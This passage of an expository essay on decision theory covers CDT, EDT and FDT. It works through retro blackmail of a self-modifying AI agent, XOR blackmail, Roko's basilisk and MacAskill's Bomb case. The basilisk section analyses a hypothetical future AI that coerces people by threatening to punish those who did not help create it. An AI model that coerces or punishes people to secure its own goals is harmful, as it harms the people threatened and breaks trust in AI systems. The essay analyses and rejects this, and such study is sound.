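If followers of CDT would pay to commit themselves to refusing blackmail, an artificial agent that can edit its own code might seem able to solve the problem itself. It could start with CDT, notice that following CDT attracts blackmail, and switch to a better theory. Its programmers would then not need to settle which decision theory is right.

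Soares and Fallenstein agree that such an agent would replace CDT, but argue that the replacement would still be faulty. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the agent is copied, any change to its code will carry over to the copy, so an agent that follows CDT changes its code to cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. After the copying, its choice has no physical effect on the copy. It therefore sees no benefit in changing, even though the copy will make the same choice, and both players defect.

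The agent wants the same thing at both times, but CDT later recommends a different act. An agent that notices this will try to prevent it by rewriting itself at time t so that from then on it does whatever would have been best, judged by causal effects from t onwards. The resulting theory is sometimes called "Son-of-CDT". It recommends one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines the agent after t, and two boxes if she examined it before.

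Retro blackmail is meant to show that it matters if an agent does badly in situations that began before it improved itself, even if it does well in all others. The demand and the damage are the same as in counterfactual blackmail, but the researcher has a copy of the agent's *original* source code. After he obtains it, and before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it will refuse to pay. The agent knows all this. The researcher knows that the agent will have this chance, so he uses the original code to predict whether it will modify itself and what it will do afterwards.

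A follower of CDT regards the researcher's model of it as a separate thing that it can't affect. It therefore sees four possibilities, with its losses in millions of dollars:

| | The model accepts the change | The model declines the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the change | 0 | −150 |
| The agent declines the change | 0 | −100 |

If the model accepts the change, the researcher expects a refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the model declines, he releases it, and an agent that can still pay loses $50 million less than one that has made itself refuse. Declining is never worse and may be better, so the agent declines. The model reasons the same way and also declines, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent pays him $100 million.

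The agent would even pay to avoid the improvement. If it thinks that the model will decline the improvement with probability p, then declining is worth 50p million dollars to it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that p = 1 may be consistent, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the improvement. After also paying the researcher, it would have lost $149 million, which by its own reckoning is $1 million better than accepting, although an agent that accepted would have lost nothing.

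Being able to change itself before the theft doesn't help the agent, because it can still reason that the researcher will read its original code, which nothing it does now can alter. A reader of Soares's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) asked why a self-improving agent wouldn't find the best decision theory by itself. A reply in the comments explained the general difficulty, which is that the agent uses its current theory to predict which changes would be improvements, and a faulty theory can be wrong about that.

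An agent that follows UDT considers only cases where it and the model do the same thing. It loses nothing if both accept the change and $100 million if both decline, so it accepts. If it has no chance to modify itself, it refuses to pay, as in the proof search above.

Choosing a policy is not enough to get this result. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that chooses whole policies but judges them only by their causal effects. This agent refuses in counterfactual blackmail, but pays in retro blackmail because it treats the model's behaviour as fixed. Giving up updating without accepting logical effects therefore explains the refusal of threats only in counterfactual blackmail.

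Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of FDT who is holding the blackmail letter doesn't want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay. In her view, a procedure that returned "switch and pay" would attract blackmail as much as one that returned "pay".

### Replies on behalf of causal reasoning

The researcher in retro blackmail doesn't force the agent to stay as it is, though some readers have suspected that he does, unfairly, by simulating its former self. An agent disposed to accept the change would also accept it in his simulation, and he would then leave the agent alone. The agent keeps its weakness because its theory wrongly implies that it is too late to remove the weakness.

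Another reply keeps causal reasoning but moves the commitment back in time. The agent does whatever a follower of CDT would have bound itself to do before its code existed, or even before the universe began. This works in retro blackmail because the researcher's copy and the running agent have a common origin, and a commitment made before that point would have shaped both. It doesn't work when two programs reason alike by coincidence, such as machines built by species in distant parts of the universe, because no commitment, however early, would have influenced the other program. Since an early enough commitment also deals with retro blackmail, the case is a weaker argument for logical effects than it first appears.

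Causal decision theorists can also accept the result. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that it is rational to want to bind oneself now and to choose differently later. On their view, the agent in retro blackmail is unlucky to have had its code stolen and makes the best choice it has left. This position is consistent, and causal decision theorists give the same reply about Newcomb's problem. It is harder for someone designing an agent to accept, because the designer can still decide what the original code will be. The designer has a causal reason to write code that refuses, so even a designer who follows CDT would choose not to build a CDT agent here.

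### What the blackmailer has to be like

All three cases need a blackmailer who can tell how the target would respond. One commenter on Soares's post objects that CDT gives the right answers whenever other agents can't read one's mind, and that mind reading is uncommon. Soares answers that people constantly reveal how they make decisions. They judge one another's trustworthiness in a moment, and they know a good deal about how other humans think because they are human themselves. This knowledge is enough to make many situations resemble Newcomb's problem. But it supports refusing blackmail only when the demand is a large enough fraction of the damage, because a rough impression of someone's character is far less accurate than mechanical blackmail requires.

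The blackmailer must also act on what he learns. In each case, he threatens those who would pay and spares those who wouldn't. This rule is part of the problem's description, and the target knows it when she chooses her policy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a later defence of a modified FDT, argues that decision theory begins to turn into game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. On this view, the blackmailer is also a player and could have adopted a different rule.

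If the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless, e is 1, and a follower of FDT pays whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. Now suppose the target thinks the blackmailer is probably a perfect predictor who spares refusers, but might be someone who threatens everyone. The probability that he threatens everyone then replaces e, and in mechanical blackmail paying becomes the better policy once that probability exceeds one in a thousand.

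The blackmailer forecasts whether a target will refuse before he threatens anyone, because he stands to lose $150 million or $1,000,000 if the target does. If sending the threat and carrying it out cost him nothing, he could threaten everybody and collect from those who paid. He would then have no reason to find out who would refuse, and a policy of refusing would no longer deter him.

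## Extortion where paying changes nothing: the XOR letter and Roko's basilisk

A blackmailer who loses by carrying out his threats has a reason to leave alone anyone who refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an extortionist who makes no threats and so has nothing to lose. He sends his letter only when the recipient either has escaped some misfortune and would pay, or has suffered it and would refuse. A follower of EDT pays him, but a follower of CDT, who pays ordinary blackmailers, does not.

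### The XOR letter

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He predicts how she would respond, and he sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

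- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose the predictor never errs and the letter has arrived.

A follower of EDT takes the letter as given and asks which act would be better news. If she pays, the first statement must be the true one, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the second must be true, and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But the house had termites, or didn't, before the predictor wrote to her, as a comparison of the two policies shows:

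| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If she has termites, her policy affects only whether the predictor sends her the letter. If she doesn't have termites, a policy of paying costs her $1,000.

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981, as Levinstein and Soares recall, that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it chooses acts because they would be good signs, even if they do no good. Such a policy often doesn't change even the agent's own beliefs. For example, someone who fears a bad medical result gains nothing by leaving the envelope sealed, because she is still just as likely to be ill. Managing the news seems to work in the XOR letter case because the predictor's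 rule ensures that everyone who pays on receiving the letter has a sound house.

A defender of EDT might point out that, among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out people with termites who would have paid. They never get the letter, and they still lose $1,000,000.

### Two reasons for refusing

A follower of CDT refuses to pay because nothing she does now can affect whether there are termites. After reading the letter, she may think termites are likely or unlikely, depending on what she expects the predictor to have forecast. But that probability is the same whether she pays or refuses, and paying costs $1,000.

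A follower of FDT thinks that her output affects whether the letter comes, as in mechanical blackmail, but not whether the house has termites. In Levinstein and Soares's account, she reasons that paying would cost her an extra $1,000 whether or not there are termites, so refusing is better in both cases. In fact, someone with termites whose policy is to pay would get no letter and would keep her $1,000, so the two policies are equally good in that case, and refusing is still never worse.

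The followers of CDT and FDT reason differently about what would have happened had they paid. If both refuse and find termites, the follower of CDT says that had she paid, the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a predictor who never errs would have erred. The follower of FDT says she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter. They make the same choice here, but in ordinary blackmail, where the harm itself depends on the prediction, the follower of CDT pays and the follower of FDT refuses.

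In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, a reader of Levinstein and Soares's paper accepts that the best policy in advance is never to pay. But the reader objects that for a recipient who already holds the letter and faces a perfect predictor, paying seems to guarantee a house without termites. Soares replies that paying only wastes $1,000, because she can choose the row in the table above but not the column. He adds that, as in ordinary blackmail, her answer matters even in a situation that never arises, because if she would refuse to pay when her house is sound, the predictor can't send the letter unless she has termites.

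### Why self-knowledge doesn't rescue EDT

Defenders of EDT answer the smoking lesion with the tickle defence, which doesn't work for the XOR letter. Ellery Eells argued that a smoker who notices her own craving already has whatever evidence smoking would give her about the lesion, so smoking is no further bad news. With the XOR letter, the link between paying and termites comes from the predictor's rule and not from the agent's desires, so paying is still good news even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

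Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ratification doesn't help EDT either. In this test, which Richard Jeffrey proposed, an agent supposes she has made a decision and checks whether she would still want to carry it out. A follower of EDT who is sure she will pay concludes that her house is sound. But she still regards refusing as a sign of termites, so she pays. Their argument assumes the forecast matches what she actually does, even if she changes her mind at the last moment. If the predictor forecast only her decision, someone who had decided to pay would do better to keep her money, and only refusing would pass the test.

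She would also refuse if someone convinced her that she had no chance of paying, since EDT then assigns no value to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's objection to this kind of remedy, which is that a theory can hardly be the correct theory of choice if it works only when someone else has identified the best act and persuaded the agent that she will take it.

### What each policy costs

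Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The average losses are:

Policy of paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Policy of refusing: p × $1,000,000

A policy of paying adds (1 − p) × $1,000 to the expected loss and does not change p. If p is 10%, a payer loses $100,900 on average and a refuser loses $100,000. Evidential reasoning can also show that refusing is better, provided that adopting a policy is not itself evidence about termites. An EDT agent who learns of the scheme before the predictor makes his prediction would therefore spend up to $900 on a device that stopped her from paying.

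EDT goes wrong here because the agent first updates on the letter and then treats her act as evidence about the termites. An agent who avoids either step refuses to pay. A follower of CDT updates but doesn't treat her act as evidence, while an evidential reasoner who chooses policies using her prior probabilities doesn't update.

The original version by Soares and Fallenstein, evidential blackmail, has much larger stakes. An artificial agent that plays the stock market assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force out the head of a company it has invested in and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher, who can predict what the agent will do, finds out whether there is a scandal and then follows the same rule in deciding whether to ask for $100 million. Once the message arrives, EDT favours paying, because it treats the choice as one between losing $100 million and losing $150 million.

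| Policy | Chance of receiving the message | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99.6% | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | 0.4% | $0.6 million |

An agent that pays therefore loses an extra $99.6 million on average, although the expected loss from the scandal itself is only $600,000. The researcher collects only when there is no scandal, so he profits most from rumours that are alarming but probably false.

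The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares suggests that an accuracy of 51% could be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. Suppose the chance of termites is 50% and the predictor is right 51% of the time, whatever the agent does. Given the letter, the chance of termites is 49% if she pays and 51% if she refuses. To a follower of EDT, that difference is worth $20,000, so she pays the $1,000. In the stock-market version, the agent would pay only if the researcher were right more than about 99.8% of the time. The scandal is so unlikely that, even with 99% accuracy, most of his letters to refusers would be mistakes.

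### Replies from the evidential side

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, raises the possibility, familiar from counterfactual mugging, that the agent is only a simulation run by the predictor. Treutlein argues that the agent's uncertainty about whether she is simulated makes her reasoning "more updateless". *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2020) considers similar remedies for EDT in the transparent-box case and finds this uncertainty more dependable than precommitment.

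With the XOR letter, whether the agent pays depends on how she counts herself. The simulated agent sees the letter whether or not the house has termites. If the agent reasons that someone has her experience in either case, she learns nothing from seeing the letter. The chance of termites stays at p whatever she does, and if she cares about the real agent's money, she refuses. She may instead think that she is twice as likely to be in a world that contains two of her. If she pays, there are two of her in a world without termites and one in a world with them. If she refuses, it is the other way round. Starting from p = 1/2, the chance of termites is then one third if she pays and two thirds if she refuses, so she still pays.

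A commenter under the LessWrong post *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* defends EDT differently, arguing that blackmail is essentially a violent attack and that attackers could single out the followers of any theory, so losing to them doesn't show that a theory is bad. The commenter adds that people who pay ransomware attackers often think they are better off for paying. But this predictor, like the one in Newcomb's problem, responds only to what people would do, not to the theory they follow. He also doesn't harm people who refuse, so the comparison with ransomware is weak.

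The comparison would be closer if the predictor wrote to everybody and put termites in the houses of those he expected to refuse. A policy of paying would then protect the house, and followers of EDT and FDT would pay. A follower of CDT would think it too late for paying to help, so she would refuse and have termites. A follower of FDT therefore refuses the XOR letter because her policy doesn't affect whether the harm happened, not merely because the harm is in the past.

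### Roko's argument: a threat without a message

An extortionist might not need to send a letter if the target could work out the demand herself. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future artificial intelligence might extort money in this way from people living before it existed.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice must choose whether to leave a large sum of money for Bob, who will exist only after she has chosen. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she has left him the money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows his exact program and is certain that he will exist one day, so she seems to have a reason to leave the money, although Bob has never contacted her.

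Roko applied this to a superintelligent AI that acted on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that would let a machine pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. It would especially target people who had thought about this possibility, since they could best predict its behaviour. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. The argument's later name comes from the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

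The argument needs three premises:

1. Alice can predict whether Bob would punish her, and Bob can tell that she can.
2. Bob has a reason to punish her after she has already chosen.
3. Alice would give in.

Suppose that Alice's help is worth b to Bob and that punishing her would cost him c. She helps with probability h if his policy is to punish refusal, and with probability h₀ if it isn't. The policy benefits Bob only if

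(h − h₀) · b > (1 − h) · c

The left-hand side is the value of the extra help, and the right-hand side is the average loss from punishing. If Alice can't predict Bob, or would refuse anyway, then h equals h₀ and the policy gains Bob nothing.

### Which replies survive commitment

The most common reply is that punishing Alice would waste Bob's resources and gain him nothing, because her choice is in the past. LessWrong commenters made this point against Roko at the time, and Yudkowsky called it "the most blatant obstacle" in 2014. The reply is right if Bob follows CDT. It is also right if he follows EDT and has seen that Alice didn't help, since his actions can't be evidence about a fact he already knows, or if he follows TDT and updates on her refusal before considering his options. But if he follows UDT, he judges the whole policy by the prior, so he might punish her. Yudkowsky granted that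 the reply is doubtful under most theories that recommend cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The reply also fails if Bob can commit himself before Alice chooses, but that is hard because he doesn't exist yet. A promise he makes later can't influence her choice. His builders would have to bind him while she was still deciding, and she would have to know about it. Otherwise he must rely on her predicting his policy.

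This makes the first premise the weakest. Bob would most like to make Alice believe he will punish her and then not do it, so the threat works only if she knows him well enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become the target of such blackmail even on purpose. Bob's ability to commit doesn't weaken this reply, because a commitment that Alice can't detect doesn't change what she does. But the reply depends on what people know, so it wouldn't help an Alice who had Bob's code.

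Alice could also adopt a policy of refusing. In his first response to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which agents accept beneficial trades with distant agents and ignore blackmail, but that he couldn't yet prove it formally. Refusing works if Bob decides whether to punish by considering how Alice would respond, since he would then see no benefit in punishing her, but not if he will punish refusers whatever her policy is. (The later case of the baron and the countess covers what happens when each side tries to make the other adapt.) As in ordinary blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of suffering the damage anyway is below d/D, which may be tiny for a penalty as bad as torture.

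Arguments that rest on a tiny chance of an enormous loss resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible stakes are infinite. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, discusses the basilisk and the wager together. A standard objection to the wager is that other gods might punish the same belief. Similarly, some other future agent might punish people for helping to create Bob. If both agents are equally likely and equally harsh, helping Bob doesn't reduce Alice's risk of punishment.

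This objection holds even if Bob can commit, since his rivals could commit too. But it works only if the two risks are almost exactly equal. If the punishment is a million times as bad for Alice as the burden of helping, she does better to help Bob if this lowers her overall risk by just over one in a million. The objection also fails if Alice is certain that Bob will exist and no rival will.

### The deletion of the post

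Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later explained that he thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, because an AI that pursued humanity's considered values would not torture people. But he thought some variant might be dangerous to those who worked it out, and that nobody should publish such ideas.

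The ban drew attention to the argument. RationalWiki, which had an article about LessWrong, inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the magazine *Slate* gave a similar impression in 2014. LessWrong maintains that users generally rejected it and that outside accounts cite no evidence to the contrary except the ban. This is LessWrong's description of its own community, but the ban had also prevented users from explaining their views on the site. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake". According to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko also came to regret writing it.

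## Refusing when the threat has already come: Bomb and the charge of irrationality

Someone whose policy is to refuse blackmail will receive few threats, but if a blackmailer misjudges her and threatens her anyway, she must knowingly accept ruin rather than pay a smaller sum. Many philosophers think she should pay once the threat has come, however good her policy was beforehand. They take the fact that FDT tells her to refuse as evidence that it is wrong as a theory of rational choice.

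### Stormy and Donald

Schwarz explains the objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a story about blackmail. Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she demands hush money and he exposes her, both suffer, because everyone learns of his indiscretion and her blackmail. Paying is better for him, and Stormy knows this, so she makes the demand. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. On the standard view, which Schwarz shares, Donald would be better off if he were irrational, but that doesn't make exposing her rational.

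In a starker version, a secret would ruin you if it came out, and the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting people but not perfect. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also finds it odd to judge a refusal by imagining a situation with no threat to refuse. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

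The error limit worked out for mechanical blackmail implies that a follower of FDT who would lose $1,000,000 refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer errs less than once in a million cases. She would therefore pay any ordinary blackmailer. When a reader made this point, Schwarz replied that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible. That possibility is enough for his objection, though the required reliability makes the case rarer than it first appears.

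Defenders of FDT say people who refuse to give in to blackmail end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people we compare. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. Over whole lifetimes, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz thinks the second comparison matters to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build, but not to an agent deciding what to do.

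The engineer could also protect an agent by giving it different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, exposing her is his best act even under CDT, and she has reason to leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have protected people in this way without changing how they reason. Defenders of FDT object that this changes the problem, since Donald now wants something else. Pride is also less selective than FDT. In mechanical blackmail, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so a follower of CDT would refuse only if she valued defiance at more than $999,000. She would then also refuse a blackmailer who chose his victims at random, whereas a follower of FDT would pay him.

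Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make someone's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children, while a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and happy. Defenders reply that the comparison changes the son's theory but not the father's. If sons always shared their fathers' theory, most sons of CDT followers would never be born. This reply answers the comparison between theories, but the man already exists, and his choice won't change that.

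### The bomb in the left box

The best-known objection of this kind, from Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doesn't involve a blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which of two boxes, Left or Right, the agent would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she left that box empty. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

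Followers of CDT and EDT pay $100 and take Right. A follower of FDT compares the two policies. Let V be the amount in dollars at which she values avoiding this death. The average costs are:

Policy of taking Left: V × 10⁻²⁴

Policy of taking Right: about $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless V is more than $10²⁶. If V is $10 million, that policy costs her less than a trillionth of a cent on average. She therefore takes Left, although she can see the bomb.

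MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that similar principles could be stated for near-certainty.

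One commenter suspects that the horror of the example distorts people's judgment, since many would refuse $100 if it carried even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. A follower of FDT would then knowingly lose $1,000 when she could have lost $100. This is less shocking, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so the objection doesn't depend on the horror.

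### Judging the policy by the odds

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is one of several replies to MacAskill. Commenters under MacAskill's critique reject Guaranteed Payoffs because of Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker is safe in the city, she is certain that paying the driver would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Anyone who thinks she should pay therefore rejects the principle.

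A more recent case against FDT challenges this reply. In it, everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if she expects you to cut off your leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Being awake is worth far more to you than the leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, so if you follow FDT, you cut off your leg, but few people would think you should. The driver asked for the money and earned it, whereas nobody gains from the loss of the leg. The hitchhiker may therefore seem obliged to pay because people should keep bargains, in which case Parfit's example gives less support to choosing policies.

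Demski argues in the comments that a decision problem has to include how agents come to face it. In Bomb, that includes the predictor, and by MacAskill's own figures, agents disposed to take Left almost always find it empty and keep their $100. If the problem were only that Left kills and Right costs $100, a follower of FDT would take Right. Demski compares the objection to a gambler calling her bet foolish because she lost, even though the odds had been a trillion trillion to one in her favour.

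But the gambler and the passengers made their choices before they knew the outcome. The agent in Bomb knows that the bomb is there and can still take Right. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash. A follower of FDT would refuse to board, since her willingness to back out doesn't make planes crash. But in Bomb, the agent's willingness to take Right leads the predictor to plant the bomb. That is a good reason to want, beforehand, to be someone who would take Left. Both sides accept the odds, but they disagree about whether it is also a reason to take Left once she knows the bomb is there.

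MacAskill doubts that anyone should judge choices by a prior. He argues that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has found that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that a follower of UDT would also choose hummus, because her policy can depend on what she learns.

Some defenders dismiss Bomb because followers of FDT would almost never face it. They compare MacAskill's objection to criticising someone for not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to her, was going to win. But the agent in Bomb knows that the bomb is in Left, and the objection doesn't depend on the extreme odds. If she values her life at $10 million, FDT tells her to take Left whenever the predictor's error rate is below one in 100,000. With an error rate of one in 200,000, about five in every million such agents would burn to death.

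### Whether she might be the simulation

Since the predictor in Bomb runs a simulation, the agent might wonder whether she is the simulation. In comments on MacAskill's critique, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai ask what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so the predictor expects Left. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb must be real, and the predictor must have made a rare mistake. Her response to seeing a bomb did not influence the prediction, so even a follower of UDT takes Right.

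If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the agent's answer can depend on what she expects herself to do. Suppose she cares about what happens to the real agent, whichever of the two she is.

- If she expects to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb. Since she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real agent $100.
- If she expects to take Right, the real agent will almost certainly see a bomb too, so she is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left would carry an even chance of death, so she takes Right.

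Either expectation leads her to do what she expected. Uncertainty about being simulated can therefore justify taking Left only for someone who already expects to take it.

Dai also considers an agent who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she takes Right. Dai grants that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for designing an AI, which needn't have selfish desires. As in counterfactual mugging, reasoning that she might be the simulation doesn't help if the predictor uses a cruder method than simulation.

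### What an unexpected threat teaches

An agent who is disposed to take Left and then sees a bomb has good reason to doubt what she believed about the predictor. Suppose she had given a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor plants a bomb regardless of the prediction. A genuine predictor would plant a bomb for this agent only once in a trillion trillion cases. After seeing the bomb, the agent should consider it about 10¹⁸ times as likely that the predictor plants bombs for everyone as that a genuine predictor made a rare mistake.

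Some defenders conclude that her policy probably had no influence on what she sees, so she is free to take Right. One reader reasoned the same way about the blackmail letter.

However, under FDT she can't make that exception after the fact. She values her life at $10 million, so the one-in-a-million chance that the bomb would be there regardless adds $10 to the average cost of taking Left. That is still less than the $100 cost of Right, so she takes Left, even though she is now almost certain that her policy made no difference. She would take Right only if she had initially put that chance above one in 100,000.

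She can't solve this by resolving to give in whenever a threat surprises her. Every threat would surprise someone who expected to refuse, so she would give in every time, and a blackmailer who could predict this would threaten her. If she wants her policy to deter him, she has to allow for such surprises before he makes his prediction.

### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation, since someone could always reward or punish people for following a particular theory. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, meaning those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box.

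Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the standard is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the game still seems unfair to her. One would like to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

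Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, argues that even the standard example favours one side. In his case, Newcomb's Revenge, a transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would have taken both boxes there, and nothing if she would have taken one. Everyone has reason to take both boxes in the Revenge. People who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take two get $1,001,000.

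Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, because the demon rewards a disposition in both cases. But in the Revenge, the million depends on what someone would do in a different problem, so no disposition about the Revenge itself can earn it. This difference explains why Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems differently, though it doesn't answer the causal decision theorists' complaint about the original.

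Schwarz also points out that "depends on" is ambiguous. If it refers to evidence, followers of EDT often do better than followers of FDT. MacAskill similarly argues that each theory does best by its own definition of expected utility. Which disposition works better also depends on the world people live in. One of Schwarz's readers thinks that people constantly judge one another's trustworthiness, while demons who take revenge on one-boxers are rare. That seems true, but it supports FDT as a good way to live in a world like ours, not as the definition of rational choice.

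Bomb appears to be fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since what happens to the agent depends on her disposition in that problem and on the predictor's rare mistakes. Calling it fair doesn't settle whether she should take Left. FDT does better if one measures success before the prediction, but CDT and EDT do better if one measures it after she sees the bomb.

### Which predictions depend on the agent

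MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, without modelling anyone's reasoning. A follower of FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its appeal, since the intuition for taking one box didn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. Armstrong, among others, agrees that people should take both boxes here, because taking one wouldn't change anyone's nationality.

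The same distinction limits protection from blackmail, since a policy of refusing can't deter a blackmailer who chooses victims by their nationality or wealth. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that taking one box must be right if we assume subjunctive dependence between the predictor and the agent. But that argument doesn't explain how to tell whether the assumption holds for a predictor who uses both psychology and crude generalisations.

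MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things carry out the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute the same function if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. Armstrong replies that the outputs only need to correspond, so a translation between them is enough. This resolves the calculator example, but many physical processes correspond to one another under some translation, and Demski agrees that a satisfactory account would have to rule out most of these correspondences.

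### Refusal as a commitment

MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately. Under his view, global causal decision theory, the test for anything, including an act, a habit or a character, is whether it would have the best effects. Paying the blackmailer can then be the right act, even though the right disposition is to refuse. A refusal would be an irrational act resulting from a rational disposition.

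Demski prefers a theory that doesn't separate the two, and sees it as an advantage of FDT that its followers, unlike those of CDT and EDT, wouldn't want to switch theories before facing later problems. But a critic can accept that FDT would be a good theory to adopt and still deny that every act it recommends is rational.

In 2026 a sympathiser granted the critics much of this and proposed treating FDT and similar theories as accounts of what to commit to, leaving the question of which acts are rational to ordinary decision theory. The agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She then refuses blackmail, pays the driver who rescued her and takes Left in Bomb. She needn't claim that burning to death is her best available act or that she can change the past. She is loyal to her earlier self, as someone might get up early because she resolved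 to the night before.

Both sides can agree that such commitments are useful, but it is less clear that resolving to keep one is enough. In Schwarz's account of binding, an agent who has really bound herself carries out her plan without making another decision. If the agent in Bomb can still take Right, she has to decide whether to keep her commitment, and the two sides disagree about that decision as they did before. If she would break her commitment, a good predictor will have expected this.

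The commitment may also come too late, because a researcher can use a copy of an agent's code from before it improved itself, as in retro blackmail. Supporters of the reframing reply that this doesn't matter for people, because nobody has predicted them closely enough. That seems right, but it doesn't help a program whose original code someone has already copied.

### A refuser who destroys herself

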